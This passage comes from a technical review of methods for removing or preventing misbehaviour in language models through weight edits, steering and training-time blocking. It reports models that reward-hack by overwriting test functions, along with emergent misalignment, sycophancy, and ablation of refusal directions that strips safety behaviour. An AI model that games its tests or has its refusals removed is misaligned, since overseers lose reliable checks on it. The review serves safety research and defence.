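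They offer three explanations for why labeling some hacks also suppresses others. First, a model that already gets its reward from detected hacks is under less pressure to discover new ones. Second, the discardable part may make undetected hacks likely enough that they cause only small updates to the rest of the model. Third, the discardable part may contain features that absorb most of the learning from those hacks. The first explanation can't account for the supervised result, because the examples there are fixed. On the second, they note that routing did better than an inoculation adapter, which is a discardable part trained in advance. They consider their evidence for the third weak.

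None of this shows that hacking is low rank. The discardable part is a nonlinear branch in every layer, and Ward and colleagues didn't measure how many directions it used. They also created the separation during training instead of finding it in an existing model, so the method doesn't help someone who receives a model that already hacks. The method can also fail during training. If the model comes to produce only hacks, it never learns the honest task, and useful skills can end up in the part the researchers delete.

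### Vampires and werewolves

Gradient routing needs a monitor to label hacks. An independent researcher asked whether a direction could label them. The researcher used Qwen3-4B, which solved programming problems and could overwrite the function that tested its solutions. The researcher computed the direction from about 20 pairs of hacking and honest solutions, then routed the gradients of answers that scored high on it to a LoRA adapter that could be discarded.

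Without routing, the model hacked 32.3% of the time. Routing with the hacking direction reduced this to zero, but so did routing with a direction computed from the difference between vampires and werewolves. A random direction left hacking at 9.4%, so a comparison with random directions alone would have made the effect look specific to the hacking direction.

A shortcut in the setup explained this result. To save computing time, the researcher had inserted four hacks from another source into each batch for the first 30 steps, but no honest solutions from that source. The router only had to distinguish inserted text from the model's own writing, and any meaningful direction could do that. A study that inserts ready-made hacks therefore also needs to insert honest answers from the same source.

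The researcher then removed the shortcut and tested how well directions classified the model's own answers. The score combined precision P (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) and recall R (the share of hacks that get flagged), with more weight on precision:

F = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

In the residual stream, directions from the pairs scored 0.37 and 0.33, and the vampire direction scored 0.26. Even a direction fitted to the true labels scored only 0.69, about the score for 76% precision and 50% recall. Some directions scored higher elsewhere in the model, but none computed without labels exceeded 0.45. Full training runs confirmed that these directions weren't precise enough to route gradients.

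This sets a limit on one-direction classifiers in this environment, but a mediocre classifier can still be useful as a training penalty. In earlier experiments with the same model and loophole, a probe trained on labeled answers was right only about 80% of the time during RL, yet using it as a penalty kept the hacking rate at 0%. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, the rate reached 15% on average.

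The researcher's last attempt was made without routing. The two halves of an adapter started with opposite signs of the hacking direction, in the hope that hacks would strengthen one half and honest solutions would strengthen the other. The trained model hacked 52.9% of the time. Deleting the half meant for hacks lowered this to 19.5%, and the model still solved 17.2% of the problems.

A control with the signs reversed casts doubt on the direction's role. If the starting direction had steered hacks into one half of the adapter, reversing it should have put them in the half that was kept, and most of the hacking should have survived deletion. Instead, the hacking rate was 22%, with 15% of problems solved. On a test of 32 prompts, the difference in hacking between the two versions amounts to less than one prompt. Deleting half of a trained adapter may explain most of the reduction in hacking,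 whichever way the direction pointed.

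## Subtracting a direction from a trained model

Subtracting a whole weight update restores the original model, which removes any misbehavior the update introduced but also everything useful the model learned in the same training. A defender therefore needs to subtract something smaller, either the harmful part of the update or a direction estimated from another training run. The methods in this section edit the weights once, unlike directional ablation and activation capping, which act on the model's activations as it runs.

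### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treated all of a model's weights as one long vector θ. Their task vector is the change that fine-tuning makes to it, which they scale and add back to the original weights:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original, θ_new = θ_original + λτ

With λ = 1 this gives the fine-tuned model. A negative λ moves the original model away from the task.

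Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, after which 57% of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the original model. This lowered the original model's rate of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while its perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity. Fine-tuning the original model on harmless comments instead left 1.8% of outputs toxic.

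The same method worked less well on a newer model. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) report that subtracting a toxic task vector from Llama-2-7B lowered its toxicity score on one benchmark only from 79.1 to 73.1. The model's average score on four tests of reasoning and knowledge fell from 35.9 to 31.5. They suspected that the toxic vector included changes that any fine-tuning would make, and that subtracting these damaged the model's general abilities.

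To separate these changes, they compared the toxic update with seven fine-tunes on unrelated material, such as physics. For each matrix, let U₁ and U₂ hold the output directions of two updates. The eigenvalues of

P₁P₂, where P₁ = U₁U₁ᵀ and P₂ = U₂U₂ᵀ

are the squared cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. Damirchi and colleagues counted a direction as shared if its eigenvalue exceeded 0.85, which for two updates means an angle below about 23 degrees. Subtracting only the unshared part of the toxic update lowered toxicity to 32.1, and the average on the other tests stayed between 34 and 35.

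This method works only with low-rank updates. If an update to a square matrix has full rank, UUᵀ is the identity matrix, so every direction in the toxic update counts as shared and nothing is left to subtract. Using the method on a full fine-tune would require truncating the updates to a lower rank first, and the result would depend on the rank chosen.

### Subtracting one fine-tune from its opposite

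*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, isolates a behavior by a different comparison. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behavior and another to show its opposite, and take the difference:

w = θ₊ − θ₋ = τ₊ − τ₋

In contrastive weight steering, adding αw to a model's weights should strengthen the behavior, and subtracting it should weaken the behavior. The training data came from the model's answers to simple questions under a system prompt that asked for the behavior or its opposite. The system prompt was deleted before fine-tuning.

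Subtracting τ₋ from τ₊ cancels whatever the two fine-tunes have in common. Let c be the change that teaches the answer format and b the change that makes the model more sycophantic, both of length 1 and perpendicular. If τ₊ = 3c + b and τ₋ = 3c − b, then 90% of the squared length of τ₊ comes from c, but w = τ₊ − τ₋ = 2b contains none of it. Any other difference between the two sets of answers stays in w. If the unsycophantic answers are also shorter and ruder, subtracting w from the model makes its answers shorter and ruder too.

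On sycophancy tests that differed from the training questions, subtracting w worked better than steering activations with a persona vector. The gap was largest for the content of answers, since activation steering often changed only their tone. Weight steering also partly reversed sycophancy that a model had learned during fine-tuning on another task, without losing the gains on that task. In one such task, users proposed solutions to math problems, and their solutions were always right in training but always wrong in the test.

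For misalignment, the main experiment added an "evil" direction instead of removing one. Activation steering carried over less well than the weight edit to multiple-choice questions about ethical and unethical actions, and when the model reasoned before answering, it produced more answers that contradicted the reasoning. These results support a weight-space version of claim (a), that adding a direction causes the behavior. The sycophancy experiments more closely resemble a defense. The researchers tested only one kind of activation steering, and their narrow multiple-choice tests for side effects could easily miss damage to longer answers.

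They also used the evil direction as a detector, by computing its cosine with the weight update from a new fine-tune. With a few exceptions, the cosine distinguished fine-tunes on data that cause emergent misalignment from control fine-tunes. An auditor could use this test without finding a prompt on which the model misbehaves. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, by contrast, projecting an update onto a misalignment direction from activation space barely distinguished misalignment from sentiment. A direction learned in weight space may match weight updates better because it also specifies which inputs each matrix should respond to.

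### One line in weight space can have any rank

Contrastive weight steering moves a model along a single direction, w, which has one entry for each of the model's weights. But when w is reshaped into weight matrices, they can have any rank. The difference between two rank-32 adapters has rank up to 64 in each matrix, and the difference between two full fine-tunes can have full rank. Success with a single direction is therefore not evidence for or against claim (d). Testing the rank of w would require truncating its matrices to a lower rank and comparing the result with the full w scaled down to the same length.

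Counting singular values in an adapter doesn't answer the question either. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests with LoRA ranks from 4 to 20. Each update had exactly as many non-negligible singular values as its rank allowed, but the rank only slightly affected safety.

A line in weight space also differs from a direction in activation space. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, worked out when one can stand in for the other. If s is the strength of a weight update and h(x, s) the resulting state for input x, then for small s

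h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s

The derivative is a vector in activation space, so a small weight update acts like steering with a vector that depends on the input. Averaging the derivative over many inputs gives an ordinary steering vector. The approximation gets worse as s grows and when the derivative varies a lot between inputs. Kunda and colleagues found that vectors made this way controlled behavior more accurately than existing activation-steering methods.

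Averaging a weight update's effect over inputs can cancel it entirely, even at rank 1. For example, if v·x is 1 for medical questions and −1 for legal ones, the update uvᵀ adds u on medical questions and subtracts it on legal ones, so its average effect over an equal mix is zero. No fixed steering vector can reproduce this update. This may be part of why weight steering generalized further than activation steering.

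Fine-tuning and steering also act on different parts of a layer, which adds its output F(x) to the incoming state x. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that fine-tuning changes only F, while steering after the layer acts on the sum x + F(x). Training both together gave better results than training either alone.

### Filtering a fine-tune through a safety subspace

Some defenses rely on the alignment update, the difference between a company's chat model and its base model, instead of estimating the misbehavior. They use the update's leading singular directions to decide which parts of a later fine-tune to trust. Tests by Ponkshe and colleagues, mentioned at the start, are the main evidence against this idea.

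Let U_k hold the k leading output directions of the alignment update to one matrix, and let P = U_kU_kᵀ. For a later update Δ, Ponkshe and colleagues compared two projections:

parallel: PΔ, orthogonal: (I − P)Δ

The parallel projection keeps only what the fine-tune writes inside the subspace, and the orthogonal projection removes it. The energy-kept ratio measures how much of the update lies inside:

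‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

They ran these tests on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They repeated the tests with a subspace from narrower training, in which they fine-tuned the base models only on safe answers to risky questions. The ratio was about the same for math and harmful updates. At equal energy, the leading directions strengthened both more than random directions did.

The more realistic test used contaminated data, in which 20% of the examples were harmful and the rest were math problems. Orthogonal projection lowered both harmfulness and math accuracy, whereas a defender would want to lower only harmfulness. Removing the leading alignment directions lowered math accuracy more than removing random ones did, for a similar drop in harmfulness.

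Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that no selective removal is possible, but their results from parallel projections of the same contaminated updates are a little less clear-cut. Each cell below gives accuracy on grade-school math, followed by a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. "Half" means half of the available dimensions.

| Model | No update | Random half kept | Leading half kept | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
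| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 52%, 1.68 | 55%, 1.80 | 60%, 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61%, 1.47 | 64%, 1.57 | 65%, 1.69 | 73%, 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74%, 1.30 | 75%, 1.48 | 75%, 1.60 | 81%, 1.96 |

In every model, the leading half carried 0.12 points more harmfulness than the random half. Its advantage in math accuracy shrank from three points in the smallest model to none in the largest. The leading directions of the two larger models may therefore carry somewhat more harm than math skill. But these differences are small, and a one-point difference in accuracy on this test is within sampling error.

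### What subspace overlap can miss

A safety subspace might still exist outside the leading alignment directions, so Ponkshe and colleagues looked for one by comparing the updates with each other. For each update, they took the fewest leading directions that hold a chosen share of its energy. They measured overlap as before, by the average squared cosine of the principal angles.

The harmful update overlapped more with the math update than with the alignment update, which is the opposite of what we would expect if harmful training worked by undoing alignment. With the narrower safety training, the largest overlap was between the safety and math updates. The harmful update may have overlapped more with the math update because both were short fine-tunes of the same chat model, whereas the alignment update came from a company's much longer training.

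Average overlap can also miss a single shared safety direction, even if removing that direction would completely change the behavior. Two 100-dimensional subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 1%, which is less than the 2.4% expected by chance in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Ponkshe and colleagues found no distinct safety subspace in activation space either. Activations for harmful prompts from two datasets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with activations for math prompts. But this measure of overlap ignores sign. If harmful prompts have a component of 3 along some direction r and harmless ones have −3, r can be a leading direction for both sets. That counts as perfect overlap, even though r separates the two sets perfectly. The result is evidence against safety having a region of its own, which is a version of claim (e),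 but it is compatible with the refusal direction and doesn't settle whether one direction controls a particular behavior.

### Soft projection

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same alignment update and reports much better results. Its soft filter keeps changes inside the subspace and shrinks the rest, on the assumption that safe changes resemble earlier alignment training. Ponkshe and colleagues' orthogonal test instead removes changes inside the subspace, on the assumption that harmful training acts along the directions that alignment used. The soft filter is therefore closer to the parallel projection.

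CSULoRA uses both the input and the output directions of the alignment update, enough of each to hold 95% of its energy. This splits a LoRA update into four blocks. One lies inside both subspaces, two lie inside only one of them, and one lies outside both. The method keeps the first block unchanged and multiplies each other block b by

γ_b = 1 / (1 + E_b / E_ref), where E_ref = E_inside + 0.05 × E_total

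E is energy. If the four blocks have energies of 5, 20, 25 and 50, then E_ref is 10 and the last three blocks shrink to 33%, 29% and 17% of their original length. The whole update keeps about 11% of its energy, so it is about a third as long as before.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions mixed with 1,000 harmful examples. The table gives the score on an instruction-following test, then the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse. SafeLoRA, an earlier method, applies a hard projection to selected matrices. RESTA uses task arithmetic with the sign reversed, adding a separately computed safety vector to the weights.

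| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.6%, 2.7% | 76.5%, 2.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 83.0%, 60.6% | 84.4%, 48.9% |
| SafeLoRA | 80.9%, 62.1% | 85.1%, 4.0% |
| RESTA | 66.5%, 5.2% | 63.6%, 6.5% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2%, 1.7% | 85.8%, 1.4% |

On Llama, CSULoRA removed the harm completely and kept 60% of the gain in instruction following. On Gemma, it kept all of the gain, but so did hard projection, which also removed nearly all of the harm. The evidence for using a soft method instead of hard projection therefore comes mainly from one model and one random seed.

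The case for the subspace is weaker still. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues did not compare it with a random subspace, or with the same adapter shrunk uniformly to the same length. Shrinking the update may stop a model from complying with harmful requests before it impairs instruction following. If so, multiplying the whole adapter by one third might have worked as well. They also detected refusals by searching for certain phrases, so an answer without such a phrase counted as a successful attack even if it was harmless, and a disclaimer followed by harmful instructions could count as a refusal.

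### Do better directions answer the objection?

Defenders of subtraction can reply that the alignment update contains everything that turned a base model into a chat model, including how to follow instructions and format an answer, so its leading directions are bound to matter for math. The narrower safety update has the same problem, because a base model that learns from safe answers also learns to answer questions. A contrastive direction, computed by subtracting one fine-tune from an opposite one with the same starting point, would cancel much of this shared learning. Ponkshe and colleagues did not use this method, so their results don't count directly against it. Damirchi and colleagues got an improvement by discarding shared directions, which supports the reply.

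Mou and colleagues make the stronger claim that LoRA training on refusals puts safety into a subspace nearly perpendicular to what the model already does. On Llama-3.1-8B, their adapter lowered the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) from 18.3% to 0.5%, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 54.5 to 53.5. Full fine-tuning on the same refusals lowered the MMLU score to 9.3, partly because the model had begun to refuse harmless questions.

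To explain the difference, they compared the eight leading input directions of each update with the eight leading input directions of the original matrix. The largest cosines were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. A value below 0.1 is not far above what random directions would give across so many comparisons, so the LoRA update avoids the eight strongest of the original matrix's thousands of directions. Two updates can both avoid those directions and still overlap heavily with each other. Ponkshe and colleagues measured the overlap between updates, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Mou and colleagues also trained adapters on code and finance, which were more similar to the original weights and did more damage than the safety adapter, so safety may be somewhat easier to separate than those skills.

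For a filter, the more relevant comparison is between safety and the useful skill a defender wants to keep. CSULoRA tested instruction following with data that were 5% harmful, while Ponkshe and colleagues tested math with data that were 20% harmful. They also measured harm differently. A fair comparison would start from one contaminated fine-tune, use the same tests and judge throughout, and vary only what is removed. It would separately remove the leading alignment directions, a contrastive direction and a random subspace, leaving the same amount of energy in the update each time. It would also test shrinking the whole update uniformly. If removing the contrastive direction lowered harm more than uniform shrinking did at the same math score, that would be good evidence that the removal is selective.

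### Adding a safety direction instead

The same arithmetic can add a safeguard. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it writes more along the refusal direction ŝ:

W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

This edit is called rank-one safety injection. The vector w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and for an input t the edit adds α(w̄·t)ŝ to the output. Since w̄·t is the average of the entries of the original output Wt, the size of the added term has no obvious connection to whether the request is harmful. The edit probably works by moving the model closer to refusing in general, with harmful requests crossing the threshold for refusal first.

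The results fit this reading. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 81.3% to 99.5% in Yi-6B, while compliance with harmless ones fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, refusal rose from 90.4% to 99.3% and compliance fell from 98.6% to 91.4%. The larger Qwen2.5 models lost at most about one percentage point of compliance. Jailbreaks also became less effective. The success rate of one collection against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%.

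Abu Shairah and colleagues also edited "uncensored" models, whose developers had trained them not to refuse. Because these models hardly refused at all, the researchers had to add a system prompt telling them to reject harmful requests before computing a refusal direction. Using this direction raised refusal in a 3-billion-parameter model from 50% to 86%, and the model no longer needed the prompt. When they computed the direction without the prompt, refusal fell to 33.6%. Extracting a direction from a model that rarely shows the behavior can therefore have the opposite of the intended effect. This is also a problem for removing misalignment, because many misaligned models misbehave in only a few percent of their answers.

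Injection makes a rank-1 edit to each matrix it changes, but it doesn't test whether a misbehavior is low rank, because it strengthens a safeguard and leaves the harmful knowledge and any misaligned tendency in place.

### Judging a subtraction

A direction may capture only the style of the dataset used to find it, so a successful subtraction should also reduce the behavior on prompts unlike those in that dataset. Activation steering against sycophancy failed in roughly this way when it changed the tone of answers but not their content.

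The first place to look for side effects is behavior that resembles the target. For example, sycophantic agreement and factual agreement can both produce "yes, that's right". *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) measured how much of a sycophancy direction was captured by the ten main directions of variation in sycophantic agreement, and how much by the ten in factual agreement. The two shares were almost equal, with a ratio of 0.94. Subtracting such a direction could make a model argue with users who are right, and a benchmark of general knowledge might not detect that.

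Broader side effects are hard to summarize in one number. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combines eleven measures of side effects on two Gemma 2 models and compares activation steering with asking for the behavior in the prompt. It also tests a million random weightings of the measures to check that the choice of weighting didn't decide the outcome. With the weightings drawn evenly and each method at its selected strength, in over 99.9% of draws no method beat the prompt on both effectiveness and side effects. The result was less robust when one or two measures had almost all the weight. A user can't remove an edit to the model's weights by changing the prompt, which is an advantage this comparison doesn't count.

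As with steering, a random-direction control is necessary but easy to beat. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested ten random vectors and directions for critical roles, which weren't built to target sycophancy. On Gemma, the role directions reduced sycophancy clearly more than the random vectors. On Qwen, they worked about as well at moderate strengths as a direction built for sycophancy. Beating random vectors therefore doesn't show that a direction is specific to the behavior. For weight edits, a comparable control would be a contrastive direction for an unrelated trait, with the same rank and length.

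### Whether the behavior comes back

People often fine-tune models again after release, so a subtraction also has to survive further training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested this for refusal in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* They removed or weakened the refusal direction in the weights of five chat models. They then trained all the weights further on ordinary data, either with example answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals, or by reinforcement learning from a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

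| Model | Original | After the edit | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |

Training on examples restored most of the lost refusal, although only about one example in a thousand encouraged refusing. Reinforcement learning restored almost none. Because the two kinds of training also used different data, this difference doesn't show that one method is generally safer. When Glass and colleagues instead strengthened a direction for short answers, training on examples undid about a quarter of the effect on average, probably because the data did little to reward long answers.

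One might expect that training had simply restored the deleted direction. To check, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly each matrix W writes along the direction d, and how much of the lost strength had returned:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_retrained‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

A ρ of 1 would mean full recovery. After training on examples, ρ averaged 0.01 for the refusal edit. Training did change what the matrices write along d, but the change was almost perpendicular to the original pattern, with an average cosine of 0.07 across all their runs. They conclude that the models work around the edit instead of reversing it.

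The models may still use the old direction, however. The row dᵀW determines how much the matrix writes along d for each input. For example, this row might originally have had length 10, but a component of only 0.1 toward the inputs that harmful requests produce. After the edit sets the row to zero, training can add a new row of length 0.1 that points straight at those inputs. The matrix then writes exactly as much along d for harmful requests as it did before, even though ρ and the cosine between the old and new rows are both 0.01. Removing d again after retraining would show whether refusal still depends on it, but Glass and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try this.

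Refusal is an imperfect stand-in for the misalignment a defender would want to remove. Chat training had heavily reinforced refusal, and the later data still rewarded it, whereas ordinary data seldom reward misaligned answers. A direct test would subtract misalignment from a model, train it further on data with a few harmful examples, and give the same training to a copy that had never been misaligned. If the repaired model became misaligned sooner, the subtraction had not fully removed the misalignment. Until someone runs that test, the safest policy is to measure the behavior again after any further training, as Glass and colleagues recommend. Checking only that the edit was still in the weights would have missed every case they found in which refusal returned.

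## Blocking or absorbing a direction during training

A developer who controls the fine-tuning can try to keep a misbehavior out of the model, which may be easier than removing it later. One way is to block a direction, preventing the model from using it during training. The developer can also absorb the misbehavior by supplying the unwanted trait from outside during training, so that there is little pressure on the model to learn it, and then removing that supply. Gradient routing, described earlier for reward hacking, absorbs hacks into chosen weights, and projecting gradients onto directions from clean training is a form of blocking. If the developer has to choose a few directions to block or supply, the method works only if those directions account for most of the misbehavior.

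### Blocking directions in the activations

The best-known blocking method is concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe how it works. The developer first fine-tunes the model normally and records how its activations change. Principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder breaks the changes down into candidate directions, and a person or another model reads the texts that activate each candidate most and picks those that represent the unwanted concept. The developer then starts the fine-tuning again, this time removing the chosen directions, the columns of Q, from every state at selected layers:

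h′ = h − QQᵀh

This is directional ablation with several directions at once. Training also computes gradients through the ablation, so they don't push the model to write along these directions before the ablation. The ablation applies only during training.

According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, the method cut emergent misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. They removed only the misalignment direction, in a band of late layers, while training a rank-32 LoRA on insecure code. Of the finished model's coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead. Removing the single misalignment direction therefore prevented about 60% of the misalignment. They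 trained each model only once.

It is less clear how much of the narrow skill survived. The model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, close to the random control's 10.4%. But a similar fine-tune without ablation, trained for another experiment, did so about 28% of the time. If the two measurements are comparable, ablating even a random direction eliminated much of the narrow skill.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on harmful advice while removing a persona subspace taken from the original chat model. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same subspace after fine-tuning cut misalignment by only about a third, so the subspace seems to matter more while the misalignment forms than afterwards.

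However, the share of answers that gave bad advice like that in the training data also fell, from 90% to zero. The two results aren't independent, because Nadaf measured both with the same alignment score, and anything that makes all answers look aligned will bring both to zero. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish removing misalignment from removing the ability to represent a bad character.

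### Blocking changes to the weights

Nadaf also tried removing the subspace from the weight gradients, so that the trained matrices couldn't change what they write along it. This had no effect on the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without it.

One possible reason is that a matrix can write more along a direction r even if its own weights don't change. Suppose it already writes 2r for each unit of input along v. If earlier layers learn to send it 3v instead of v, it writes 6r instead of 2r. Ablating the activations prevents this, but filtering the gradient does not. Nadaf gives a different explanation, that the subspace found in the activations barely overlaps with the directions in which fine-tuning changes the weights.

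A method that takes its direction from the weights did better. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, first train an ordinary LoRA and keep only the largest SVD piece of each matrix's update, u₁v₁ᵀ. They then train again from the original model, removing from each gradient G the part that matches this piece:

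G′ = G − (u₁ᵀGv₁)u₁v₁ᵀ

This doesn't change what the original matrix does with u₁ and v₁. It blocks only one of the 16.8 million independent ways a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can change.

The method needs no examples of misbehavior, but it assumes that the largest piece is the harmful one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that every example of insecure code pushes the model toward the same malicious character, which adds up to one large piece. The coding task involves many skills, such as writing different kinds of flaw, and each contributes a smaller piece. They also assume that the model predicts the character less well than the task, so the character produces larger gradients. Under these assumptions, they prove that the largest piece approximates the character. But a brisk tone or a fixed answer format could also add up to a large piece, so the developer still has to check what the largest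 piece does.

In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, the method removed all the misalignment caused by training on insecure code and kept 98% of the task performance. In a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. It also more than halved a political shift that another model picked up from right-leaning financial advice on Reddit.

The insecure-code result is strong evidence that a misbehavior can be compact in weight space, but it comes from LoRA fine-tunes. Recovering the misalignment that Drake and Eberstadt produced by full fine-tuning on medical advice took up to 256 pieces per matrix, so blocking one piece per matrix might do little there.

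Another kind of block protects good behavior. In Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, the aim is to keep a model's refusals intact while it learns an ordinary task. For each matrix, they collect the inputs X that harmful prompts produce and find the null space, the set of input directions in which none of these inputs has any component. If P projects onto the null space, the adapter's update becomes

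ΔW = BAP

Px is zero for every recorded input x, so the adapter has no effect on those inputs, however long it trains. The method also freezes the parts of the original weights that respond most to harmful prompts and starts the adapter from the parts that respond least.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on grade-school math, this gave a harmful score of 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for the best earlier method, and higher math accuracy (28.0% versus 26.0%). The guarantee covers only the recorded inputs. A new harmful prompt may have a component in the null space, in which case the adapter can change the model's response. Recording more prompts reduces this risk but shrinks the null space, which disappears once the inputs span every dimension. The method therefore works only if harmful prompts leave some input directions unused, which is a much weaker condition than requiring safety to be confined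 to a few directions.

### Longer training finds other routes

A model under pressure to fit harmful data may learn to use directions that the developer didn't block. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this directly. They compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice and found 20 sparse-autoencoder features, all at layer 20, that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. They then trained again with a penalty on these features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

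λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ its activation in the original. The penalty is zero unless the feature rises above its original level. For features that fall with misalignment, the signs are reversed.

After one pass through the data, a moderate penalty lowered misalignment from 40% to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. With a penalty 100 times as strong, the rate was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing all layers after the twentieth worked better, and misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with little extra incoherence. Penalizing the same 20 features also worked for fine-tunes on other kinds of bad advice and on vulnerable code. Across six datasets, misalignment fell by 93% on average, while the models still gave the harmful answers they were trained to give in the narrow domain. Penalizing random features had little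 or no effect.

With more passes through the data, the misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. It also came back when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the later layers, so its return didn't depend on those layers learning to work around the block. When they replaced the layer-20 state with the original model's state at each generated token, the misalignment disappeared. The signal must therefore already have been present at layer 20, in directions the penalty didn't cover. They searched again and found more features there that could steer the model toward misalignment. Blocking the old and new features together kept misalignment lower during long training.

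This is some of the clearest evidence on how compact emergent misalignment is. Blocking twenty features in one layer suppressed most of it during one pass over 5,900 examples, but not over several passes. The model could also become misaligned in other ways, but training used them only when the easier ones were blocked.

Misalignment often appears only late in training. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical fine-tunes, stopping early avoided the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. A blocking method that has succeeded only in short runs might therefore be delaying a problem that stopping early would also have avoided.

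### Supplying the trait with a vector

Preventative steering, from Chen and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* (2025), adds a trait's direction during fine-tuning instead of blocking it. To find the direction, the developer prompts a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then its opposite, and takes the difference in mean activations as a vector v. The developer adds αv to the residual stream at one layer during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterward. The steered model already shows the trait, so it fits the data better from the start and training needs to change the weights less.

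In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering on two Qwen models and one Llama model. They fine-tuned each on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts), which raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The strongest preventative steering prevented only part of each trait. Sycophancy scores were 28% in Llama and 60% and 76% in the Qwen models, while hallucination scores were still between 70% and 95%. General knowledge and coherence barely changed.

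The hallucination vector had a larger effect on refusal than on hallucination. Steering with it lowered the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 61% to 22% in Llama, from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen model and from 91% to 6% in the larger one. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had probably weakened refusal, and the steering prevented much of that. This side effect is desirable, but it is evidence against claim (e), that the direction carries the trait and little else. Sycophancy steering slightly raised the success rate in Llama, from 8% to 12%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and did not compare the vectors with random ones.

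### Supplying the trait with an adapter

A fixed vector in one layer can supply only part of a trait that depends on the input or on several layers. Riché and colleagues developed inoculation adapters, which use a LoRA instead. The method has three steps.

1. Train a LoRA on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They can come from a different subject area than the later task.
2. Freeze this adapter, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the real data, which contain both wanted and unwanted traits.
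3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

In most of the experiments, attaching the first adapter lowered the loss on the real data before the second adapter had learned anything, as expected if the first adapter already explains part of that data.

The experiments also address a weakness in much of the work on emergent misalignment. If a model is trained to give bad medical advice and the only goal is to prevent misalignment elsewhere, any method that stops the model from generalizing will look good. Riché and colleagues therefore used nine setups that each paired an unwanted trait with a harmless one that should carry over to new prompts.

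| Model | Trait to keep | Trait to suppress |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | stating confidence levels | poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | academic references | misalignment from medical advice |
| OLMo-2-32B | technical terms | misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | writing in capitals |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | advertising products | misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
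| Llama-3.1-70B | French | answering in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | writing in capitals | hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B (base model) | writing in capitals | sycophancy |

The last three setups test traits that a prompt can't reliably bring out, because the model refuses, lacks the ability or follows instructions poorly. In one of these, the cipher setup, the training data contained only enciphered French, but with an inoculation adapter the model learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher.

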